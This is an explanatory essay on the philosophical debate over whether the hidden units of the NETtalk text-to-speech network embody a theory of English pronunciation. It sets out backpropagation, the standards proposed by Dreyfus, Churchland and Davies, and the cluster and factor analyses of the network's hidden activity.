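# Whether the hidden units of a trained network reveal a theory of its domain

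## The question and the text-to-speech network it was asked about

An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple units, which pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Its designers choose how many units it has and how they connect, but they write no rules for the task. A training procedure presents examples, compares the network's answers with the correct ones, and changes the connection strengths a little each time. Networks usually have hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, and training determines what each one responds to.

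After a network learns a skill such as reading English aloud, its hidden units show regular patterns of activity. Philosophers and network researchers have disagreed since the late 1980s about what those patterns mean. One view is that the network has abstracted a theory of its domain, the subject matter of the skill. Such a theory consists of unchanging features and relations among them that determine the right response to any situation. The rival view is that the network has only acquired connection strengths that give good answers, and that the features observers find in it reflect its training history as much as the structure of English. Much of the argument has concerned NETtalk, a small network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to turn written words into speech sounds (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987).

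Today's language models are networks of the same general kind as NETtalk, but they have billions of connection strengths, while NETtalk had fewer than twenty thousand. Researchers examine the hidden activity of these models to find out what they have learned. A claim that a pattern inside such a model stands for some concept is the sort of claim people made about NETtalk, and it has to answer the same objections.

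### Units and weights

Each unit has an activity level between 0 and 1, which it works out in two steps. It first adds up what reaches it, multiplying the activity of every sending unit by the weight of the connection between them. A weight is simply the strength of a connection. If it is positive, activity in the sender pushes the receiver up; if it is negative, it holds the receiver down. In symbols, unit *i* receives the total input

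$$E_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the activity of unit *j* and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from *j* to *i*. The unit then squeezes this total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-E_i}}$$

A total of zero gives an output of 0.5, a total of 4 gives about 0.98, and a total of −4 gives about 0.02. The function's graph is a flattened S, roughly like the graph of a nerve cell's firing rate as its input grows. Each unit also has a threshold, which shifts the curve to the left or right. In practice the threshold is one more weight, on a connection from an extra unit whose output is always 1.

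The units are arranged in layers, and activity runs from the input layer through the hidden layer to the output. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives a small example that shows why the hidden layer is needed. A network had to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input carries any evidence of symmetry, so the network could not detect it by adding up the inputs one by one. After training, it did so with two hidden units. In each, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row cancelled to zero and left both units off. The weights along each half of the row were in the ratio 1:2:4, so only a symmetrical row could cancel exactly. Anyone can work out with pencil and paper what these two hidden units do, but not what eighty do in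 a messier task.

### Learning from error

Frank Rosenblatt built a network that could learn, the perceptron, in the 1950s, but interest collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an analysis in 1969 of how little a network without hidden units can do. Hidden units were hard to train because a teacher can supply the correct value for each output unit, but the task does not specify one for a hidden unit.

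Back-propagation, the procedure that Rumelhart and colleagues described, gets round this by passing blame backwards. The network first computes its output for an example in the ordinary way. The program then finds, for each output unit, the difference between the target and the actual activity, and multiplies it by the slope of the S-shaped curve at that point. Call the result δ. It measures how much a small change in the unit's total input would help. A hidden unit gets its own δ from the output units it feeds:

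$$\delta_i = P'(E_i) \sum_j \delta_j\, w_{ji}$$

where $P'(E_i)$ is the slope of the curve for the hidden unit and the sum runs over the output units. A hidden unit with a strong connection to a badly wrong output therefore takes a large share of the error. Finally, each weight from a unit *j* to a unit *i* moves by an amount proportional to $\delta_i s_j$, in the direction that reduces the error. Over many examples the average squared error falls.

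Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that deciding when each hidden unit should be active amounts to deciding what these units should represent. They also said that hidden units come to represent important features of the task domain. Philosophers later contested this second claim.

The weights start at small random values, because hidden units that began with identical weights would receive identical corrections and remain copies of one another. This randomness also means that two networks with the same design and the same training can end up with quite different weights.

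### NETtalk

Sejnowski, a biophysicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Rosenberg, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, chose English pronunciation because it mixes rules with exceptions. For example, the *a* is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". Commercial speech systems of the time, such as DECtalk, looked up common and irregular words in a table of about a million bits and applied phonological rules to the rest, while NETtalk had neither the table nor the rules.

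The network read text through a window seven letters wide. At each step it had to give the sound of the middle letter, using the other six as context. With "a cat" in the window and the *c* in the centre, the right answer was the sound /k/. The text then moved along by one letter and the network repeated the task. When a letter was silent or belonged to a group whose sound was assigned to another letter, the target was a filler symbol, so the five letters of "phone" lined up with /f-on-/.

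The input layer had 203 units, arranged in seven groups of 29, one group for each position in the window. Each group had a unit for every letter of the alphabet and three more for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one of the 29 was on at a time. Of the 26 output units, 21 stood mostly for articulatory features, such as whether the voice is on or where in the mouth the sound is made, and five coded stress and syllable boundaries. Each speech sound was coded as a combination of features. For example, /b/ is voiced, made at the lips, and a stop, while /p/ differs from it only in voicing. The network's answer was the sound whose code was closest in direction to the pattern on the output units.

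The network had 80 hidden units between its input and output layers. Every input unit was connected to every hidden unit, which gives 16,240 connections, and every hidden unit was connected to every output unit, which gives another 2,080. Counting one threshold for each of the 309 units, the network had 18,629 adjustable weights.

The designers supplied some phonetics through their choice of output code, but nothing specific to English. Sejnowski and Rosenberg remarked that the same network could have learned any language with the same letters and sounds. The dispute is about the hidden units because the designers gave them no labels.

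The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3. The program adjusted them after every word, using a running average of recent corrections to smooth the changes. It ignored errors of 0.1 or less in an output, so a letter that the network already handled well contributed nothing to the adjustment. There were two training texts. One was a phonetic transcript of 1,024 words of informal talk by a first-grader, which was difficult because the same word often appeared with several pronunciations. The other was a pocket dictionary of 20,012 words, and many of the tests used its thousand most common words.

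To hear the network's progress, they played its output through DECtalk's synthesiser, bypassing the part that converts letters to sounds. The tapes begin with random noise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. The network learned early to distinguish vowels from consonants, but it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so the output was babble. Next it learned the boundaries between words, and the babble became pseudowords. After a few passes through the transcript many words were intelligible, and after ten a listener could follow the text. By fifty passes the network got 95% of the speech sounds right. Its remaining errors tended to be near misses, such as confusing the *th* of "thesis" with the *th* of "these".

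Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested the network on a further 439 words from the same child, without any more training, and it got 78% of the sounds right. More than one sound in five was still wrong, and critics complained that listeners who understood the speech deserved some of the credit for making sense of garbled sounds. But the 78% is a count of correct sounds, so it does not depend on listeners. Memorising the training transcript could not have produced it, because the text was new to the network.

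The dictionary runs support the same conclusion. Storing the dictionary with its pronunciations and stresses takes nearly two million bits. Based on how much random damage the weights could take, the researchers estimated that each weight needed only about four bits of precision, or some 80,000 bits for the whole network. A network that small cannot hold the dictionary as a list, yet a larger version with 120 hidden units reached 90% on it after five passes, so it must have exploited regularities in English spelling. We cannot tell from the bit count whether a linguist would recognise those regularities or want them in a theory.

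A network with no hidden units, its inputs connected directly to its outputs, reached 82% accuracy on the thousand common words, while the version with 120 hidden units reached 98%. Much of English pronunciation can therefore be predicted by adding up the evidence from single letters, but the hidden units are needed where the sound depends on a combination of letters.

### Why philosophers cared

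Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had criticized artificial intelligence since the 1960s. His brother Stuart was a professor of industrial engineering and operations research there. Their 1988 paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* traced AI's ambitions to the rationalist assumption that understanding a domain means having a theory of it. A theory in this sense identifies elements that stay the same in every context and states the principles that relate them. On their account, Plato had claimed this only for subjects such as mathematics and perhaps ethics. Leibniz extended the claim to every trade and craft. He thought a skilled worker's unwritten know-how could be written down too, because it "is at bottom just another theory more complex and particular".

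Symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1960s to the early 1980s, built a research programme on this idea. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, proposed that manipulating symbols by formal rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. DECtalk fits this proposal on a small scale, since its rules are part of a theory of English pronunciation. But NETtalk read aloud tolerably well even though nobody had put symbols or rules into it. If they are necessary, the network must have contained them somewhere.

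A rationalist can answer that the network was not given a theory but may have found one, and that the theory would be in the hidden units. Many AI researchers expected trained networks to make such discoveries, and hoped this would save them from having to find the relevant features by hand. They could cite a network that Rumelhart and colleagues had trained on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about who was related to whom. Yet after training, one hidden unit distinguished English from Italian people, another coded the generation a person belonged to, and a third coded the branch of the family. The network also answered correctly on the four facts, out of 104, that the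 researchers had left out of training. These results look very much like the discovery of a small theory of kinship.

The other possibility was that skill needs no theory. Martin Heidegger and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein had both argued that people cope with everyday situations through practised know-how, which does not rest on facts and rules, and the Dreyfus brothers agreed. They saw a network that learned from examples as the first working model of how skill could exist without a theory. Dreyfus (1992) wrote in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that networks seemed to undermine the rationalist belief that intelligent behaviour in a domain requires a theory of it. He was right to write "seemed", because good performance alone does not show whether a network has learned a theory.

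According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neural networks also attracted philosophers as an alternative to the view of the mind as a digital computer, and their success in learning when starting from random weights encouraged empiricists, who hold that a simple learning mechanism could build intelligence from experience.

### The dispute in brief

Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported in 1987 that NETtalk's hidden activity fell into orderly groups, with vowels apart from consonants, and that three networks with completely different weights showed much the same grouping. A year later Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that hidden units do not in general pick out invariant features of a domain, since teaching the network one more association would change what some of them stood for. They were discussing the family-tree network and did not mention NETtalk. In 1992 Dreyfus withdrew that argument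 in note 46 to the new introduction of his book. He said it "begs the question", because a network that had found the true theory would have needed no further correcting. He kept his larger conclusion but now based it on NETtalk, saying that careful analysis had found no consistent higher-order features across networks with different starting weights. In the same note he acknowledged that relations among the activity patterns stayed the same whatever the starting weights, but he denied that these relations made up even a very abstract theory of the domain, because they depended on the correct pronunciation as well as on the letter.

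## What would count as a theory of the domain

Whether NETtalk found a theory of English pronunciation depends partly on what a theory is. Dreyfus denied that the stable relations among its activity patterns were a theory. Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, discussed NETtalk in his essay *On the Nature of Theories* (1989) and held that theories consist of this kind of structure. Further measurements of NETtalk would not settle this disagreement, which requires a standard for theories that a network could fail to meet.

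### A name for every unit

One way of finding features in a network always succeeds. Dreyfus and Dreyfus described it for the simple case of on/off units with activity running only forwards. For any unit one layer above the input, we can work out from its connections which input patterns turn it on. English almost certainly has no word for that set of patterns, but once we invent one, the unit is a detector of the feature with that name.

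Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights 2, 1 and 1. Each input is either on (1) or off (0), and the unit fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold of 1.5.

| First input | Second input | Third input | Total | Does the unit fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
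| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |

The unit fires on five of the eight patterns, and here a short description covers all five: the first input is on, or both of the others are. If the inputs were the votes of a three-member committee, with the first input being the chair's vote and counting twice, the unit would detect whether a motion had at least two votes in favor, which is a sensible feature with an ordinary name.

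But the naming procedure used only the list of five patterns, not the description, and it would have worked just as well on patterns with nothing in common. Eight patterns can form 256 sets, and a designer can make a unit of this type pick out any one of 104 of them by choosing its weights and threshold. The procedure yields a feature for each of the 104, including the empty set, which corresponds to a unit that never fires.

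A unit in the next layer up responds to certain combinations of the named features below it, so it detects a higher-order feature, and we can also invent a name for that feature. Dreyfus added in 1992 that a similar account applies to units with graded activity, like NETtalk's, if one speaks of the extent to which a feature is present.

In NETtalk the sets would be enormous. The window has seven positions with 29 possible characters in each, so the number of possible windows is

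$$29^7 = 17{,}249{,}876{,}309$$

or about 17 billion. Pick one hidden unit, count it as on whenever its activity exceeds 0.5, and its feature is some subset of those 17 billion strings. Training touched very few of them. Even at ten letters a word, the 20,012-word dictionary would supply only about 200,000 windows, or one in 86,000. So nearly every member of the named set is a string that the network never met, and most of them are jumbles that no English text contains.

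On this reading, every network would count as having a theory of its domain, even an untrained one. Before training, when NETtalk's weights were random and its output was noise, each of its 80 hidden units already responded more to some windows than to others, so anyone could have listed the windows each unit responded to most and named the sets. An interpretation that fits the untrained network equally well cannot be evidence of what training achieved. The invented names also do not help predict anything, because the only way to find out whether a new window belongs to a set is to run it through the unit.

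Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted that knowledge of a set of associations can always be redescribed as relations among "highly abstract features". They denied that this vindicates the rationalist view that the features behind a skill capture the essential structure of its domain. They were right, and their point doesn't depend on the argument about correction that Hubert Dreyfus later withdrew.

### Invariant features

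The definition of a theory that Dreyfus used, as invariant features that determine the right response, can take a mathematical form. If $x$ is a situation and $r(x)$ the right response to it, there must be features $f_1$ to $f_k$ and a rule $g$ such that

$$r(x) = g\big(f_1(x),\, f_2(x),\, \dots,\, f_k(x)\big)$$

Two situations that share all the features must therefore call for the same response. He drew this conclusion himself for a network that plays chess. Its inputs would be the types and locations of the pieces, and its higher-order features would combine these inputs so that any two positions sharing those features led to the same move.

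The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. The features could be the raw inputs, which in chess are the contents of each of the 64 squares, and then $g$ is just a huge list of positions and their moves. Or there could be one feature for each answer, such as "positions in which the knight should take the bishop", and then $g$ only outputs the move that the feature already specifies. Neither would count as a theory of chess. A theory has to lie somewhere between these extremes, and the equation doesn't determine where.

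Dreyfus's further demands rule out some of the bad cases. He required that networks of a given design, trained on a given set of examples, detect the same features whatever their starting weights, because those weights are accidental. If one training run yields a feature and the next does not, but both networks pronounce English equally well, then English pronunciation did not require that feature. He would accept networks that all picked up equivalent regularities "at some level of abstraction", so a feature could be detected by one unit in one network and by a dozen units together in another. That concession is reasonable, but it makes the demand much harder to apply, because someone has to decide how much abstraction is allowed before any two networks count as equivalent.

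Agreement between networks with different starting weights would also be insufficient evidence of a theory of the domain, because networks that share training examples can learn the same irrelevant feature. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier that labelled horses correctly by detecting a watermark on the horse pictures in its training set. Retraining it on the same pictures from new starting weights would very probably produce another watermark detector, because the watermark was an easy clue, even though it had nothing to do with horses.

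The remaining requirement is that the input to the network determine the structure. Dreyfus thought NETtalk failed to meet it because of the role of the correct pronunciation.

Taken literally, the objection doesn't work. After training, the weights are fixed and the hidden units receive only the letters in the window, so those letters completely determine the units' activity. The correct pronunciation influences that activity only through the weights it shaped during training, and the same is true of anything a network learns from a teacher.

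A better version of the demand concerns how one describes the groups. The letter *c* usually stands for /s/ before *e*, *i* or *y* and for /k/ elsewhere. Suppose a network's activity patterns for *c* fall into two clumps, one for each sound. An observer who could only describe the clumps as "*c* pronounced /s/" and "*c* pronounced /k/" would have explained nothing, as in the case of one feature per answer, because the theory was supposed to deliver the pronunciation. But an observer who found that the first clump contained the windows with *e*, *i* or *y* after the *c* would have a feature of English spelling, and could use it to work out the sound. Both descriptions fit the same two clumps, so a grouping that follows pronunciation is not evidence for or against a theory until someone has tried to define the groups by the letters alone. Dreyfus reported that the analysis of NETtalk had found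 no correlations between the patterns of hidden activity and the features of the input. That counts against a theory, but how strongly depends on what the analysts compared. Activity can be uncorrelated with each letter on its own and still depend on a combination of letters, and he does not say whether the analysis covered combinations.

The watermark needs a different remedy, since one can define it from the input without mentioning horses. It is disqualified because it appears with horses only in one collection of pictures. An observer can discover this by testing the classifier on pictures from elsewhere.

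### Familiar and unfamiliar features

The features need not also make sense to an expert, as Dreyfus showed using chess. One of his examples of a higher-order feature is unbalanced pawn structure, which chess players talk about and which depends on how the pawns of both sides are placed. If a network detected features of this kind, it would have discovered the theory that chess theorists and symbolic AI researchers had long been looking for. If its features were stable but no master could recognise them, the result would embarrass programmers who hoped to write down good features from their knowledge of chess. It would not embarrass rationalists, because they hold only that a theory exists, which doesn't imply that people already know it or have words for it.

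Dreyfus's own account of skill, which he credits to his brother, gives another reason not to make experts the judges. In this account, a beginner at chess applies rules to features such as material balance (which side has more pieces). A more experienced player also sees features that depend on context, such as a weakness on the king's side. For a grandmaster, the right move comes to mind, and there is no reason to think that the beginner's features, or any others, help produce it. If so, we can learn little from a grandmaster's failure to recognise a network's features, because grandmasters may be poor at identifying what guides their own play. Researchers have since looked inside chess programs for both the beginner's features and the context-dependent ones.

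Even hidden units that seem to code familiar features often match them only roughly. Dreyfus and Dreyfus made this complaint about the family-tree network, whose hidden units seemed to code nationality and generation. A symbolic program treats a feature as either present or absent, but some of the network's units were more active when a certain feature was present and also varied with other features. Most units had no interpretation at all. Calculations with the model also suggested that, from some starting weights, it learned the family relationships without any obvious use of everyday features.

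Kinship should also be an unusually favourable case for finding features such as generation and nationality in a network because, as they pointed out, people constructed the domain out of those features. Anyone who finds the categories of a human theory in a network should therefore ask whether any successful network would have had to reflect them. Failing to find them does not show that there is no theory.

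An unfamiliar feature and a set with an invented name both lack a word in ordinary language, but a genuine feature can be identified without the unit, while the set is defined only by the unit's behaviour. If an observer can state a rule for membership, however strange, and use it to predict which new inputs will turn the unit on, the unit detects something that others could look for elsewhere. "First input, or both others" would pass this test even if no committee had ever voted that way. A list of five billion letter strings would fail it if the list had been compiled by running them all through NETtalk.

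### A partition of activity space

Churchland's standard concerns how the network divides up the space of its activity patterns, and it does not require separate features.

NETtalk's 80 hidden units produce 80 numbers between 0 and 1 for every window, so each window corresponds to a point inside an 80-dimensional cube. The output layer maps every point to a speech sound, which partitions the cube into a region for /k/, another for /s/, and so on. Before training, windows with the same correct sound are scattered across the cube. Training shifts both the points and the boundaries until windows that should produce /k/ mostly land in the /k/ region. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, illustrate the idea in three dimensions with a figure adapted from Churchland. An irregular surface divides the space into two regions, and the centre of each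 region is the prototype of a concept. On this view, a concept is a region of the space, and an input falls under the concept when its activity pattern lands in that region.

The weights fix everything the network does, but they are too fine-grained to be the theory. If the three-input unit's weights change from 2, 1 and 1 to 5, 3 and 3, and its threshold from 1.5 to 4, it still fires on exactly the same five patterns. If the theory were the set of weights, the two units would embody different theories even though they respond identically to every input.

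Swapping two of NETtalk's hidden units, along with all their connections, rearranges the network's weights but leaves its answers identical. Its 80 hidden units can be arranged in about $7 \times 10^{118}$ orders, so every trained network belongs to a family of that many equivalent networks. If theories were counted by weights, each member of the family would have its own theory of English. Changing a single weight slightly would also produce a new theory, even if it altered no pronunciation. No two people could share a theory, because their brains are bound to differ in detail. Churchland therefore counted theories by partition, so that networks with quite different weights can have the same theory and a network can keep its theory while its weights change.

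According to *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese study of Churchland's view of theories, he identified explanatory understanding with the activation of a particular prototype in a well-trained network. A person who sees a string-like thing sticking out of a bush and realises that it is a rat's tail has activated the "rat" prototype. An astronomer who understands the stripes on Jupiter has activated a prototype for rotating, deformable bodies. In his view, the activity space of a network that identifies faces is a conceptual framework for human faces, and there can be similar spaces for voices, musical instruments, and the heavens as Ptolemy or Copernicus described them. By 2012 Churchland was calling a theory a "sculpted activation-space". He did not sharply distinguish a scientific theory from the framework someone uses to tell a flute from an oboe.

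This standard, too, may be one that no successful network can fail. If a network gives the right sound for each window, its output layer must divide the hidden space into regions that contain the right windows. Finding such a partition therefore adds nothing to knowing that the network answers correctly, unless the arrangement goes beyond what correct answers require. For example, windows that call for the same sound might form distinct groups within one region according to their spelling, or regions for related sounds might lie side by side when they could have been far apart. This can be measured by the distances between activity patterns. Exchanging hidden units changes the order of the coordinates but not the distances, so distances are a fair way to compare networks whose weights have nothing in common.

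Churchland's standard also drops the rationalists' requirement that a theory have elements and principles that could be stated. Leibniz thought the unwritten theory of a craft could in principle be written down in this form. A trained network's activation space need not divide into elements, and its only principle is that the weights determine where each input falls. The Dreyfus brothers could accept almost all of that as a description of skill without theory. To this extent, Churchland and Dreyfus disagree about NETtalk only over the word "theory". Their disagreement is substantive only over whether the network's partition of the space has parts that can be stated separately and that determine the pronunciation.

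### One cause for a pattern of responses

Martin Davies, a British philosopher, approached the question through an older debate about grammar. Noam Chomsky had proposed that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that they cannot state. W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same speech. If the speaker has none of them explicitly in mind, what could make one set the right one?

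The same difficulty arises with a network. Budding imagines one that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but it fits a rule about slit and round pupils equally well. New pictures, such as a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils, could distinguish between the two rules, but they would show only what the network does, not what inside it produces that behaviour.

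Davies's solution was to ask whether a single component "operates as a causal common factor" in producing all the responses that share a pattern. If one does, the process is what he calls causally systematic with respect to that pattern, and the system can have tacit knowledge of the corresponding rule. If a system has instead memorised the same answers, each one has a separate cause.

The *a* is long in "gave", "save", "cave" and "wave", and a teacher would explain all four by a single rule, that a final *e* after one consonant lengthens the vowel. NETtalk conforms to this rule if it pronounces the words correctly. To know the rule tacitly, it must also contain some component, perhaps a unit or a combination of units, that produces the long vowel in all four. If an experimenter disabled that component, all four words should lose their long vowel, and so should "lake", while "cat" should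 not change. If the network had stored the words one at a time, the damage would change the pronunciation of "gave" but not "save". NETtalk is too small to store its whole dictionary as a list, so many words must share some machinery, but we can't tell from its size which words share which parts.

The comparison with "cat" is essential because every signal in NETtalk passes through the hidden layer, which makes the whole layer a common factor in everything the network does. Switching off all 80 hidden units would certainly ruin both "gave" and "save", but it would prove nothing about final *e*. A component is evidence that the network has a particular rule only if it affects the responses that fall under the rule and largely leaves the rest unchanged.

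Davies set two further conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something, as letters and speech sounds do, and inputs that belong together must share a property that the common cause responds to. He thought that networks with distributed representations, in which many units jointly stand for each thing, fail the second condition. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property for the cause to respond to. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), he also argued that our everyday conception of ourselves as thinkers supports the hypothesis of a language of thought, roughly that thinking operates on sentence-like inner symbols. Connectionism conflicts with that hypothesis, so it is at least apparently in tension with how we ordinarily understand our own minds.

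In NETtalk, the shared property does exist at the input. Each letter has its own unit at each position in the window, so the same two units are on for the *a* and the final *e* in "gave", "save", "cave" and "wave". Davies's worry applies to the hidden layer, where the different first letters also affect the units and make the four activity patterns different. An experiment would be needed to tell whether one component still does the same job in all four.

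Budding argues that present-day language models satisfy a weaker form of the condition. These models first convert each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings receive similar lists. Budding proposes that it is enough for related inputs to be represented by similar lists, provided they then engage the same cause. She cites as evidence an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who located the place where a model seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and altered it so that the model put the tower in another city. The change carried over to rewordings of the question and to questions about the tower's surroundings, as one would expect if the answers had a common cause rather than a separate memory for each sentence.

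Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and it concerns single facts. A model can have one cause behind all its statements about where the Eiffel Tower is without having a theory of geography, which would also have to relate places to one another. Davies's standard is strict about causes, but a single network can meet it for just one rule, whatever networks with other starting weights do, and the common cause need not have a description that a person would understand. Dreyfus instead required features that recur from one network to the next and determine the right response across the whole domain, so a network could meet either standard without meeting the other.

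### Standards and tests

The standards call for different measurements, and only the first is free of charge.

| Standard | What must be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names (Dreyfus and Dreyfus) | Each unit responds to some set of inputs | No test is possible, because every network passes |
| Same features from any start (Dreyfus) | Networks with the same design and examples detect equivalent features | Train several networks from different starting weights and compare them |
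| Features fixed by the domain (Dreyfus) | The features belong to the subject matter, and one can define them without citing the right answers | Define each feature from the input alone, then predict hidden activity on new inputs from other sources |
| Same partition (Churchland) | Networks group inputs alike, beyond what correct answers require | Compare the distances between activity patterns |
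| Common cause (Davies) | One component produces a whole pattern of responses | Alter the component and check that those responses change and others do not |

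## How hidden-unit activity is recorded and grouped

Most of these tests start from a record of hidden-unit activity, and the raw record is too long to read even for a network as small as NETtalk. In 1987 NETtalk's builders sorted its record into groups, which takes only arithmetic. Churchland and Dreyfus later disagreed about how to interpret those groups.

### From activity to a tree

The experimenter first switches learning off so that the weights stay the same for every word in the test. Text then passes through the input window as usual, and the program stores the activity of every hidden unit at each letter. NETtalk has 80 hidden units, so a thousand six-letter words would produce 480,000 numbers.

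To shorten the record, the experimenter picks a set of categories, such as the speech sounds, and averages the activity patterns for all the windows in each category, unit by unit. If a unit's activity is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 for three windows that call for /k/, its entry in the average for /k/ is 0.8. Each category becomes a single point in the space of activity patterns. The average can mislead when a category contains different patterns. If half the windows for a sound produce the pattern (1, 0) and the other half produce (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which none of those windows produces. Because the experimenter chose the categories, averages by sound also cannot reveal a grouping that cuts across sounds.

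Next comes the distance between every pair of averages. The usual measure is straight-line (Euclidean) distance, extended to as many dimensions as there are units:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Cluster analysis joins the two closest points into a group, then joins the next closest pair of points or groups, and continues until everything belongs to one group. This requires a rule for measuring the distance between groups. The complete linkage rule defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their two most distant members.

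Imagine a network with just two hidden units, and suppose the averages for four sounds came out like this:

| Sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel of "beat" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Vowel of "bit" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| /t/ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| /d/ | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Four points have six distances between them:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| "beat" and "bit" | 0.14 |
| /t/ and /d/ | 0.22 |
| "bit" and /d/ | 0.78 |
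| "beat" and /d/ | 0.92 |
| "bit" and /t/ | 0.99 |
| "beat" and /t/ | 1.13 |

The two vowels are closest, so they merge first, at a distance of 0.14. The vowel pair is now 1.13 from /t/ (the larger of 1.13 and 0.99) and 0.92 from /d/ (the larger of 0.92 and 0.78). The consonants /t/ and /d/ are only 0.22 apart, so they merge next. The two remaining groups merge last, at 1.13, which is the distance between the members that are farthest apart, the vowel of "beat" and /t/.

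The tree of these merges has two low forks joined by a high one. The long gap between 0.22 and 1.13 is the reason to believe in two groups. Cluster analysis produces a tree from any set of points, and if the merges had come at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the branches would mean very little. The height of the last merge also depends on the linkage rule. It would be 0.78 if distance were measured between the groups' nearest members, and 0.96 if all four distances between the groups were averaged. The branches here are the same under all three rules, but with messier data they may differ.

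### NETtalk's letters and sounds

Sejnowski and Rosenberg applied this procedure to a network with 80 hidden units that got 95% of the sounds right on the thousand common words. Before computing any averages, they drew pictures of the hidden units' activity for each letter of each word. About 16 of the 80 units (20%) were highly active for any given input, and most of the others were nearly inactive. The code was therefore between one that gives each item its own few units and one that spreads every item over the whole layer. A few units had an obvious function, such as one that responded only to vowels. Most helped encode more than one regularity, so examining the units one at a time would not have produced a list of features.

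They suspected that the network organised its activity around letter-to-sound correspondences, such as *c* pronounced /k/ or *c* pronounced /s/. The training words contained 79 of these, so averaging the hidden-unit activity for each one gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. They measured the straight-line distances between these points and built the tree by complete linkage.

The highest fork separated the vowels completely from the consonants. Below it, vowels fell into groups mainly by letter, so different pronunciations of the same letter sat together. Consonants followed a mixed scheme that depended more on how similar they sounded.

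The tree separates vowels from consonants, but the designers' output code partly explains this split. In that code, every vowel had a height (high, medium or low) and consonants had features such as "stop" and "nasal". Even the stress units treated vowels differently from other letters. Training therefore pushed the network towards very different outputs for vowels and consonants, so a split between them in the hidden layer is to be expected, and the order within each branch is more informative.

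### Vowels ordered by the tongue

A second study, Rosenberg's *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (1987), removed the phonetics from the output code. It trained a version of the network with 55 output units, one for each speech sound or special symbol, so the code made the vowel of "beat" no more like the vowel of "bit" than like /k/. After ten passes through about 16,000 dictionary words, this network got 90% of the sounds right in 1,000 new words, but only 49% of the words entirely right.

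Rosenberg recorded the hidden activity on the new words, with learning off, and averaged it for each of 48 speech sounds. The averages excluded windows that the network got wrong, but including them made no significant difference to the pattern. The distance between two averages was 1 − *r*, where *r* is their correlation. The correlation is 1 when two patterns rise and fall together across the 80 units and 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores the overall level of activity. For example, the patterns (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.05, 0.25) are 0.52 apart in a straight line, but they correlate perfectly, so their distance on this measure is zero.

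Vowels and consonants separated again, with two exceptions among the consonants. The vowels then divided by tongue position, which is how phoneticians describe them. Front vowels, as in "beat", "bit" and "bat", split from back vowels, as in "boot", "book" and "father". Central vowels, such as the first sound of "about", then split from the back vowels. Further down the tree, vowels made with a high tongue separated from those made with a low one.

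Consonants showed little of this. They clustered by the letters that usually spell them. One group held the sounds that *t* can stand for, alone or in combinations such as *th*, and another held /p/ and /f/, which share the letter *p* because /f/ can be spelled *ph*. Rosenberg also mentioned a finer analysis of windows with *c* in the centre, which found regularities and subregularities even among irregular cases.

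The main split is the same in both analyses, but the groupings below it are nearly reversed. Vowels were grouped by letter and consonants more by sound in the first analysis, while vowels were grouped by articulation and consonants by letter in the second. The output code may explain the difference in consonants, since a network trained to give /p/ and /b/ mostly the same output features will tend to give them similar hidden patterns as well. The choice of averages may explain the difference in vowels, because averaging by sound alone pools all the letters that can spell a vowel. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others constant, so we can't say how much each contributed. Any report of how NETtalk organises vowels therefore has to specify which version of the network was used and how its activity was averaged.

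### What ten vowels can support

A tree forces every item into nested groups, even if the items vary along a scale such as tongue height. Rosenberg therefore also used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities whose weighted sums reproduce most of the variation in the data. It first finds the weighted combination of the original variables that accounts for the most variance, then the one that accounts for the most of the remainder, and so on. These combinations are usually hard to interpret, so a second step rotates them until each depends strongly on only a few variables. A variable's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

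The variables here were ten vowels. Rosenberg left out diphthongs such as the vowel of "bite", because the tongue moves while a speaker pronounces them. Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance:

| Factor | Highest loadings | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "caught" 0.81, "father" 0.77, "bat" 0.75 | Low tongue |
| 2 | "boot" 0.91, "book" 0.90 | Tongue at the back |
| 3 | "beat" 0.81, "bit" 0.79, second vowel of "women" 0.68 | Tongue at the front |

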